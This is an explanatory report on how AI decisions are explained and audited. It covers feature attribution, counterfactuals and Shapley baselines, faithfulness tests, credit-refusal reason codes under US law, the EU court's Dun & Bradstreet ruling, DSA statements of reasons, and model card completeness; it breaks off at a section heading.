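# Standard explanation records for auditing AI models

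## What an explanation record is and what auditors need from it

An explanation record is a stored account of why an AI model produced a particular output, along with the information someone else needs to check that account. It matters most when an outsider has to judge a decision later, such as a bank examiner reviewing a refused loan or a government institute testing a new chatbot.

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application or a typed question, into an output. Its developer chooses the function's general form, called the architecture. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A simple credit-scoring model may have a few dozen weights, while a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions. Even someone with access to every weight can seldom tell from them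 why one applicant scored below another, so researchers have developed separate methods for producing explanations.

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of what an organisation does and claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the most capable AI systems, uses the word in roughly this sense. The auditor may be an employee, a contracted firm, or a regulator with legal powers, and each does different work. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, other staff build and test models, and internal auditors judge whether that work is rigorous. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, internal audit alone is too close to the company to reassure outsiders.

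Auditors also differ in how much access they have to the model. An internal team may be able to inspect the weights. A contractor often has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. A regulator who reviews the record two years later may have no working model to test.

Financial auditors have long had to write for readers outside the audit team. In the US, they follow *AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under the version that takes effect on December 15, 2026, the file must allow an experienced auditor who had no part in the audit to understand what work the team did, when it did it, how extensive it was and what it found. The team must identify the items it inspected, down to check numbers where it drew a sample, and must keep information that contradicts its conclusion.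 US bank guidance on models is less exact. The Federal Reserve's text gives documentation one short paragraph, lists interpretability measures among several options for validating a model, and excludes generative AI. Banks do not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from the guidance.

### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output, such as minus 40 points for missed payments and plus 12 for a long spell in one job. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) presents software that runs several attribution methods on models that read electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. The paper applies six methods to one trace and one model for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Four methods highlighted the P-wave, a small bump that often disappears in that condition, while the other two highlighted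 other parts of the trace. Because the methods can disagree, a stored heat map would be close to useless without the method's name. The record needs the input, the output being explained, the method and its version, every setting, the resulting numbers and, if the method samples at random, the seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, a rejected applicant would have got the loan with less debt. In one of Jang and Jo's examples, a generative model redrew a heart trace so that the estimated probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The redrawn trace had a weaker P-wave, as a cardiologist would expect, but it may also have picked up irregularities unrelated to the condition. A counterfactual record has to include both inputs, both outputs, the tool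 that made the change, and any limits on what the tool could alter. The limits matter because a counterfactual can be correct and still not help the applicant, such as one that requires being ten years younger.

Circuits and attribution graphs concern the inside of the model. A circuit is a subset of internal parts and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, and an attribution graph is a diagram, stored as data, of how internal features led to one output. Features here are patterns of activity. Researchers often extract them with a second trained network, a sparse autoencoder, and then attach short labels in plain language. So the record has to identify two networks, and it should also contain:

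- the prompt, and the parts and links with their strengths;
- the cut-off below which the analyst dropped a link;
- the labels, and who or what wrote them;
- the result of any experiment in which the analyst disabled part of the circuit and watched the output.

The cut-off is no small detail, since circuit findings do not reliably survive defensible changes of analysis, as *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports.

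Finally, a language model can write its own rationale. This kind of explanation is the easiest to produce and read, but also the most disputed, because the rationale is just more output, with no guarantee that it matches the computation that produced the answer. *Follow the Norm* (2026) acknowledges this dispute but still defends rationales as audit evidence. It argues that accountability works on the reasons an actor offers, and that even a rationale written after the fact reveals which norms the model prioritizes. This is a fair argument for auditing what a system tells people, but it doesn't establish that the rationale describes what caused the answer.

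*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a language model that gives each input a yes-or-no label, then fills in a "structured explanation record" on a second call. The record contains verbatim passages from the input, tags for the type of risk, and one edit that should change the label. The researchers test the record by rerunning the classifier, once with only the cited passages and once with those passages deleted. For generative systems in general, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, want explanations to include the prompts, the retrieved documents, calls to other software and the settings that control randomness in word choice. A stored rationale is of little use to an auditor without this information.

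### Cards, logs and explanation records

Organisations already keep documents that look similar to explanation records. A model card is a short published document on a model's uses, tests and limits, and a system card is the longer report that AI developers publish with a major model. A reader can learn from a card that a credit model performed well on 10,000 past applications, but can learn nothing about any particular application.

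A log records which model received which input, when and under what settings, and what output it returned. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to running such systems, recommends recording fixed revisions of the model and its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), along with hashes of prompts, outputs and scores. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, so comparing hashes reveals a later substitution. The guide warns that even these records do not guarantee an identical replay. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which presents a tool for hazard analysis, claims that the hashes in its log prove what the model received and returned, but notes that a rerun may produce different text.

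An explanation record adds the reason for the output and how the analyst established it. For application 4,417, the log holds the score and the time, and the explanation record holds the attribution, the method and settings used to produce it, and a test of whether it is right. Auditors need both, because even a complete log doesn't include reasons, and without the log a persuasive reason may belong to a different decision.

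### Four properties that do not imply one another

An explanation is reproducible if rerunning the same method on the same model and input gives the same result. Jang and Jo say a rerun has to control random seeds, parameters and execution settings, meaning the hardware, software and number formats in use. Few studies report all of these. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) lists further dataset, model, software and execution details that an exact rerun of the study would require.

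A conclusion is stable if it still holds under other methods or settings that a competent analyst could defend. The technical literature often uses "stability" differently. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), for example, uses it to mean similarity under changes to the input, the training data or the model's settings. In an audit, the analyst's choices matter most, because two institutions examining the same decision will rarely make all the same ones.

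Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes what the model actually computed, and researchers measure it in ways that conflict. Two common tests use s(x), the strength of the model's support for its output on input x. Sufficiency keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation cites and computes s(x) − s(cited parts only), where a low number is good. Comprehensiveness deletes the cited parts and computes s(x) − s(everything else), where a high number is good. For example, a model might refuse a loan if debt is high or income is low. If an applicant has both problems and the explanation is "high debt", the model still refuses when given only the high debt, so the sufficiency score is 0, the ideal. With the high debt removed, the model refuses because of income, so the comprehensiveness score is also 0, which is a failure on that test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for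 Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two tests and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and concludes that an evaluator has to justify the choice of test by how the explanation will be used. An auditor therefore can't check a record that gives only "faithfulness: 0.8".

Model identity is the information that specifies exactly which model, in which configuration, the analyst examined. A product name is not enough, because companies that sell access to models silently point old names at new models. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) notes that two papers written six months apart may therefore name the same model but report results from different ones.

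Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. A program that prints "income too low" for every refusal is perfectly repeatable but doesn't explain the decisions. A method that estimates attributions from random samples may come close to the truth but give slightly different figures each time. A faithful, repeatable explanation of last month's model may be wrong for this month's model.

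El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested four attribution methods on classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks, using four datasets. Three of the methods (SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT) picked the same top inputs on every rerun, an overlap of 1.0. On the neural network, however, their average faithfulness scores were only 0.43 to 0.63, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. Those scores depend on how the researchers replaced deleted inputs, so they don't prove that the methods are unfaithful, but they do show that getting the same explanation on every rerun is not evidence of faithfulness.

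The fourth method, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input. In six of twelve comparisons, its explanations also repeated perfectly, but this was an effect of one setting. When the researchers changed how LIME draws the copies and repaired the copies to obey network rules, the average overlap in those six cases fell to 0.575.

A combined score for robustness and fidelity can hide a low value in either, which is a reason to record them separately. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures each separately and then merges them into a weighted average, the Trust Score. With equal weights, an explanation that scores 1.0 for robustness and 0.2 for fidelity gets 0.6, the same as one that scores 0.6 on both, and an auditor would want to know which it was. A guarantee on the model's predictions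 also cannot replace one on its explanations. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes conditions under which the guarantee on predictions holds but the guarantee on explanations has silently failed.

### One applicant, two baselines

A single missing entry can make a record impossible to interpret. The clearest case involves Shapley values, a popular form of feature attribution that comes from game theory, where they divide a joint cost among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out the version used here. The inputs are the players, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in the set S are "present". For n inputs, the share of input i is

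sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: add the inputs one at a time, note how far the score moves when i arrives, and average over all possible orders.

However, a model cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to replace it. In this version, the analyst uses the value from a reference input, called the baseline.

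Suppose the score is f = x₁ × x₂ and the applicant has the values (2, 3), for a score of 6. One auditor chooses the baseline (0, 0) and another chooses (1, 0).

| Inputs taken from the applicant | Score, baseline (0, 0) | Score, baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| x₂ only | 0 × 3 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| both | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

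Starting from (0, 0), the two inputs can be introduced in two orders. In either order, the first moves the score by 0 and the second moves it by 6, so each input's average effect is (0 + 6) / 2 = 3.

Starting from (1, 0), if x₁ changes first, it adds 0, and x₂ then adds 6. If x₂ changes first, it adds 3, and x₁ then adds the remaining 3. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a score of (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5 and x₂ a score of (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5.

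One auditor reports that the inputs matter equally, and the other reports that x₂ matters three times as much. Both sets of shares add up to 6, and both auditors followed the formula correctly and would get the same result on every rerun. If their records omit the baseline, a third person cannot tell whether the results differ because the auditors used different baselines or because one of them made an arithmetic mistake.

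Analysts have no neutral baseline to rely on. They use all zeros, averages or random values, and the choice heavily influences the result, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point. Sometimes the purpose of the explanation narrows the options. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for someone refused a loan could use a baseline that matches that person on everything they cannot change. If x₁ were such an input, the baseline would be (2, 0) and the shares would be 0 and 6, a third defensible answer. The record should therefore give the reason for the baseline as well as its values.

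The record should also name the exact variant of the method. Another version in Sundararajan and Najmi's comparison fills in absent inputs from the training data. They tried it on a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and the ignored inputs still received non-zero shares. An auditor checking whether a lender uses an applicant's sex could wrongly conclude from such figures that it does.

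### What to ask of every record

Even a complete explanation record can mislead an auditor. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026), a small language model wrote audit reports on 60 passages of policy text. In one condition, it received evidence from inside a second model, but for the wrong case, and was not told about the mismatch. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 out of 5 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The reports were mostly correct because the auditing model could still read the passage, but only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A stronger auditor might have caught more of the mismatches, but anyone could catch them if the record tied each item of evidence to its input and model.

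Four questions apply to any document that might serve as an explanation record, from a letter refusing credit to an evaluator's report on a new chatbot:

1. Can someone else rerun the method on the same model and input and get the same result?
2. Does the conclusion survive changes of method or settings that a competent analyst could defend?
3. Does the record fix exactly which model, in which configuration, the analyst examined?
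4. Can another institution read the record and check it, including any test of faithfulness behind it?

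## Reasons given for credit refusals and removed posts

US and EU law already requires companies to explain some individual decisions in writing. A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its reasons, and an online platform that removes a post in the EU must send the user a "statement of reasons". Companies write both kinds of explanation in bulk, often about decisions that software made or helped to make. Credit letters go only to the applicant, but platforms also send their statements to one public database with a fixed set of fields, so outsiders can compare how different companies fill them in.

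### What a US lender must disclose

Two federal laws apply to credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and its rules, called Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons for a refusal or other "adverse action". The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers decisions that use a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the FCRA protects only consumers but also covers some decisions about jobs and insurance.

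A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. Its reasons for refusing credit must be specific, so it cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency in charge of Regulation B, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

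If the lender used a credit score, the FCRA entitles the applicant to more information. Consumer Compliance Outlook explains that the notice must state the score, the bureau's name, and the applicant's right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The lender must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Listing these factors does not satisfy the ECOA because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision, so an applicant can receive a separate list of reasons for each.

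Regulation B does not specify how many reasons to give. The CFPB comments only that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. That figure is based on a judgement about what helps applicants, not on how many factors affected the score.

### From a score to four reason codes

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how a lender with a scoring model produces its short list of reasons in two steps. The lender first identifies the inputs that worsened the applicant's score most. It then translates them into reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", an example from Regulation B's sample form. Lenders often group related inputs in the process, and they use their own judgement to choose the phrases. If the refusal came from a fixed rule outside the model, such as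 an automatic refusal after a bankruptcy, the lender must name the factor that triggered the rule.

The first step needs a baseline, as Shapley values do. The CFPB accepts either the average points of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average points of all applicants. The lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those from either baseline.

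The two baselines can produce different letters. Suppose a lender's scorecard gives points for five factors, the pass mark is 180, and an applicant gets 95.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 45 | 15 | 70 | 40 |
| Card balances | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Age of accounts | 15 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
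| Recent inquiries | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Time in job | 10 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 12 |

If the lender compares the applicant with the average for applicants who just passed, the four largest shortfalls are, in order, age of accounts, card balances, time in job and missed payments. If it uses the average for all applicants, they are missed payments, recent inquiries, card balances and age of accounts. A letter giving either list would be lawful, and the lender would not have to disclose which average it used.

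The lender can also leave the points, the method's name and the model version out of the letter. With only the letter, nobody can rerun the calculation, find out whether another acceptable method would have given the same reasons, or tell which model scored the application. Another institution can read the letter but would need the lender's internal files to check it.

### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

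In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB published two circulars explaining how it reads the law for lenders that use complex models. In announcing the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. Blattner and colleagues note that the circular also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any explanation technique that only approximates the model, but did not specify how. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender may not rely on the sample form's checklist when none of the listed reasons accurately fits.

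The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center, a legal advocacy group, counts 67 documents withdrawn that day. NCLC (2025) maintains that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau held that nobody is entitled to rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens.

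The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give specific and accurate reasons. It did remove the explicit warning that an explanation tool needs its own accuracy check. An auditor can still argue for such a check from the word "accurately" in the commentary, but the regulator no longer makes that argument.

### How far vendors' tools agree

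Good evidence supports making this check. Blattner and colleagues, from Stanford and the non-profit research group FinRegLab, tested the tools that companies sell to lenders for this purpose. They trained four models to predict credit card default, using US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. Two were simple models with 44 inputs each: a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a small neural network. The other two were complex models with 652 inputs each: a larger neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees).

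The researchers counted an applicant as refused if the predicted probability of default was above 10%, and drew a sample of 3,000. Each tool had to list the four inputs that drove each refusal. Five companies supplied a set of answers each, and the researchers produced four more with free software. Six of the nine sets used SHAP, software that estimates Shapley values, and three used LIME.

Because nobody knew the true reasons for any refusal, the team devised two tests of faithfulness (which it calls fidelity) and compared the tools with a random choice of inputs. In the first test, the team looked for another applicant with almost the same values for the four named inputs. If the model approved that applicant, something other than those four inputs must have mattered. In the second test, the team improved the four inputs and counted how many refused applicants the model would then approve.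 A good explanation should score low on the first test and high on the second.

| Choice of four inputs | Complex models: twins accepted | Complex models: approved after improvement | Logistic regression: twins accepted | Logistic regression: approved after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

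On the complex models, these SHAP tools clearly outperformed LIME, which was not much better than chance. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the twins test but LIME did better on the improvements test. This is a practical example of the conflict between faithfulness tests that Shanklin and colleagues proved in theory. Even with the best tool on the complex models, only 15% of refused applicants would get the card after fixing all four stated problems.

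The results also depended heavily on one small setting, which was whether a SHAP tool considered the sign of each input's SHAP value. Four of the tools picked the inputs that raised the predicted risk most, which are those with the largest positive values. The other two ranked inputs by size and ignored the sign, so they could name an input that had helped the applicant. On the complex models, one of those two had 24% of its twins accepted, while the worst of the other four had 6%. A record that gives the method only as "SHAP" would not show which setting was used.

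The researchers then counted how many of the four named inputs two tools shared for the same applicant and model. On the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP tools, which were the most faithful, shared an average of 1.79 inputs, less than half, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.31. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.38 and 1.14.

Much of that disagreement is between closely related inputs. A complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools can pick different ones. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balance or credit limit, the overlap between the better SHAP tools rose to 2.25. They find this encouraging, and it probably is for reason codes, which are also broad categories. But the sorting also raised the overlap between LIME tools from 0.31 to 1.51, although their choices on these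 models were barely better than random. Matching reason codes in two letters are therefore weak evidence that either letter is right.

Reasons also depended heavily on the model. XGBoost and the larger neural network were about equally accurate, but when the researchers applied the same kind of SHAP tool to both, only 30% of the named inputs overlapped, the highest overlap for any pair of models. If a lender has replaced its model since the decision, an auditor who applies the right method to the new model could get mostly different reasons.

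The researchers could not test the translation into reason codes, where more information may be lost, because the data provider made them conceal the names of many inputs. Their models were also less refined than those lenders use. They caution that agreement is not always desirable, since a good tool should not match a poor one, and that the regulations allow different methods.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

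EU law entitles a refused customer to more than a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people refused by an automated credit assessment a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided the information the GDPR requires. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do in practice.

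The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question on February 27, 2025, in Case C-203/22. According to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to add a counterfactual, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Providing the algorithm alone is not enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible.

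A US lender can meet its legal duty by giving "length of residence" as a reason for refusing credit, whereas a European lender would have to explain how it used that information. Still, the court was concerned with what a customer needs to understand and challenge a decision, so a firm could probably meet its standard without recording the model version or settings that an auditor would need to rerun the model.

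The court's treatment of trade secrets is more useful for auditing. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The court also ruled out national laws that deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In effect, one decision can have two explanations, a short one for the customer and a fuller one for the authority or court reviewing it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems.

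### Statements of reasons for removed posts

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires a statement of reasons whenever a platform restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The platform gives the statement to the user and submits a version without personal data to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) counts 35 fields in the database's schema after the Commission's July 1, 2025 update.

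| Subject | What the platform enters |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Whether it limited the content's visibility, payments, the service or the account; where, from when and until when |
| Ground | Illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms; the law or clause; why the content falls under it |
| Category | A value from a fixed list, such as scams and fraud, with optional keywords |
| Content | Type (text, image, video, product, synthetic media, other and so on), date and, optionally, language |
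| Facts | Free text on the facts and circumstances behind the decision |
| Source | A user's notice, a notice from a "trusted flagger" (a body with recognised expertise in illegal content) or the platform's own initiative |
| Automation | Whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated |

The schema has no field for a classifier's name, version, score or threshold, even if a classifier made the whole decision. Brandes tested the schema against ten questions that a decision record should answer. It covers four in full, two in part and four not at all. The four it leaves out include whether anyone can reproduce the decision from the record and how to challenge it. By law, the statement sent to the user must explain the options for appeal, but the public version has no field for them.

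### Same fields, different answers

Platforms filled in the database differently from the start. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, listed the content type as "synthetic media", a label meant for things like AI-generated images, in 99.8% of its statements. Pinterest and LinkedIn chose "other" every time. X said all its decisions were about illegal content, while the other platforms almost always cited breaches of their own terms.

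The automation fields were also inconsistent. TikTok reported 92% of its decisions as automated from detection to outcome, while X reported no automation, even though it dated every decision to the day the user posted the content. Facebook marked no decisions as fully automated, but Meta stated in a separate report that its systems had automatically removed 46.68 million items from Facebook between April 25 and September 30, 2023. The two accounts are consistent only if "fully" and "partially" automated mean the same thing.

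Some of this variety must reflect real differences between a video app and a professional network, but some arises because each platform had to translate its existing internal categories into the common list the Commission later published. About 83% of YouTube's statements had the keyword "other", which YouTube explained by saying that its "mapping has not yet been completed". The variety is also partly due to the schema, whose structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) argues. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the database falls short of its legal objectives, which include scrutiny of moderation decisions. But *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million statements, finds that researchers and civil society groups can use the database despite its shortcomings.

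### After the schema changed

The European Commission responded by standardising further. Platforms also publish periodic transparency reports with totals for their moderation, and since July 1, 2025 these reports have had to follow common templates, which the Commission provides with instructions. The Commission made small changes to the database at the same time to align it with the reports. In principle, anyone can now add up a platform's statements and compare the result with its report.

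In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this for the same eight platforms, using 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table gives their counts for four of the platforms.

| Platform | Own initiative, under platform's terms: database | Own initiative, under platform's terms: report | After ordinary notices: database | After ordinary notices: report |
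|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |

Each pair of figures should match. Facebook's are fairly close, and so are YouTube's for advertisements, which the own-initiative figures here exclude. Snapchat's 0.69 million own-initiative actions made up 28.2% of its statements in the database, so it submitted only about 2.4 million in all, far fewer than the 19.79 million in its report. The company may have filed the same actions under different sources in the report and the database, but that could explain only part of the difference. X reported 388,095 actions after ordinary notices, and the database contains none of them.

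Several old problems also remained after the change. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, and Pinterest put everything under "other", with the description "Pin" in 99.7% of cases. The DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn typically submitted them the same day, while the median delay at X was 30.9 days.

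LinkedIn and Pinterest said that when content breaks both the law and their terms, they report it under their terms. Snapchat and TikTok said that everything they remove on their own initiative breaches their terms. X said that when it acts on its own initiative, it never does so because content is illegal. Only Snapchat systematically used the field for content that breaks both the law and its terms, in 28.9% of cases. Each policy is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that a count of "illegal" posts across platforms reflects how platforms classify posts at least as much as how many are illegal.

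Free text seems to make up for vague categories only rarely. In 18 of the 25 statements Brandes examined, drawn from 25 platforms, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it did not know the content's date and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would go through. The sample is tiny, 23 of the statements come from a single day, and a language model did the coding, with Brandes checking it. Still, the examples illustrate a general weakness of schemas. Software can easily confirm that a field exists, but not that its contents mean anything. Brandes also found that a schema of his own for decision records accepted a record in which all 19 of the fields that mattered were blank.

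Credit letters may be just as hard to compare, but nobody can count the discrepancies, because no public database collects the letters. To find out how far explanation tools agree, Blattner and colleagues had to obtain credit bureau data, build their own models and persuade vendors to take part. Trujillo and colleagues found a gap of almost 30 million actions at YouTube from public files alone, because the Commission had gathered the statements in one place and the platforms had also described the same actions in their reports.

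## Model cards and system cards

A model card covers a whole model, while credit letters and statements of reasons each concern a single decision. Model cards are the usual documentation for public AI models, so an auditor investigating a disputed decision may well receive one.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a document of one or two pages in which buyers could see test results for different groups of people. The researchers, mostly at Google, presented the proposal at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to embarrassing failures that came to light only after companies had put their models into use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

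| Section | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and any decision thresholds |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them |
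| Training data | The same for the training data, where the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice to users |

None of a model card's nine sections covers why the model gave a particular output. Mitchell and colleagues mention interpretability methods only as something a developer might add.

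"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model's false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Someone who has read the card knows to be wary when the model labels an older man as smiling, but they cannot tell from the card whether a particular label is wrong or, if it is, what in the photograph misled the model.

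### What Hugging Face made machine-readable

Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models, turned the proposal into a file format. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card is a text file that begins with metadata in named fields that software can read. The rest of the file is free text.

The metadata covers the model's language, licence, task, software library and training datasets. Developers can also use it to name a newer version of the model or the base model, and to record whether they retrained the base model, compressed it or merged it with others. Visitors to the site can filter models by many of these fields. Developers describe intended uses, limitations, biases and most training details in the free text, along with anything they want to say about interpretability. Hugging Face describes no metadata field for explanations.

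Developers can give the free-text sections any headings they like. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in 100 cards from the site, 97 of them for information about how to use the model. A person can cope with this variety, but a program comparing thousands of cards will miss a lot of information.

Test scores have moved furthest towards being checkable by others. A newer format, which Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes as a work in progress, requires only the dataset, the task and the score. Optional entries include a hash that fixes the dataset version, a link to the evaluation logs, and a token proving that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's service with a particular testing tool. The site displays a "verified" badge if the token is valid. The published example has no entry for the model version, although the file is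 stored in the model's repository, which keeps a dated history of changes.

### How completely developers fill in cards

Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* recommends that developers write a model card but says they can publish a model without one.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the first large count of model cards, examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022, and found cards in 32,111, or about 43%. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so the models without cards were mostly ones that few people used. A search for keywords typical of each section found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4%, an evaluation section in 15.4% and an environmental impact section in 2.0%. Software had written most of the environmental sections.

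Cards have since become more common. By August 2025, 67% of models on the site had one, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), though half of the cards were shorter than about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

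The contents of the cards are harder to measure, and estimates depend on the method. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords and report safety-specific fields for 75.2% of their 500 models. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes a manual inspection of 500 cards, in which 96% lacked the section on bias, risks and limitations. The samples and the standards both differ, since a keyword search can count a card that contains little more than a stock warning. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of phrases such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of the failures the developer observed and no test procedure that an auditor could rerun.

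*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest recent count. It used a tool to convert the public documentation of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories. On average, the inventories scored 19.5% for the fields that describe the model's training, limits and risks. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

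The tool found no entry under "model explainability" for any of the 97,940 models, but it also found none under "intended use". Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, read ten cards closely and found intended uses in almost all of them. The tool must therefore be missing text that a human reader would find, so its explainability result should not be taken literally. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear.

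Studies that read cards more closely also found few explanations. Puhlfürß and colleagues found no information on explainability in ten cards, even though they had picked five of them from cards that earlier researchers had praised. Interpretability was absent from more than 80 of the 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues sampled. Neither sample is large, but together they suggest that explanations are rare in cards, though not quite as rare as Erfan and colleagues' count of zero implies.

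### The Transparency Index

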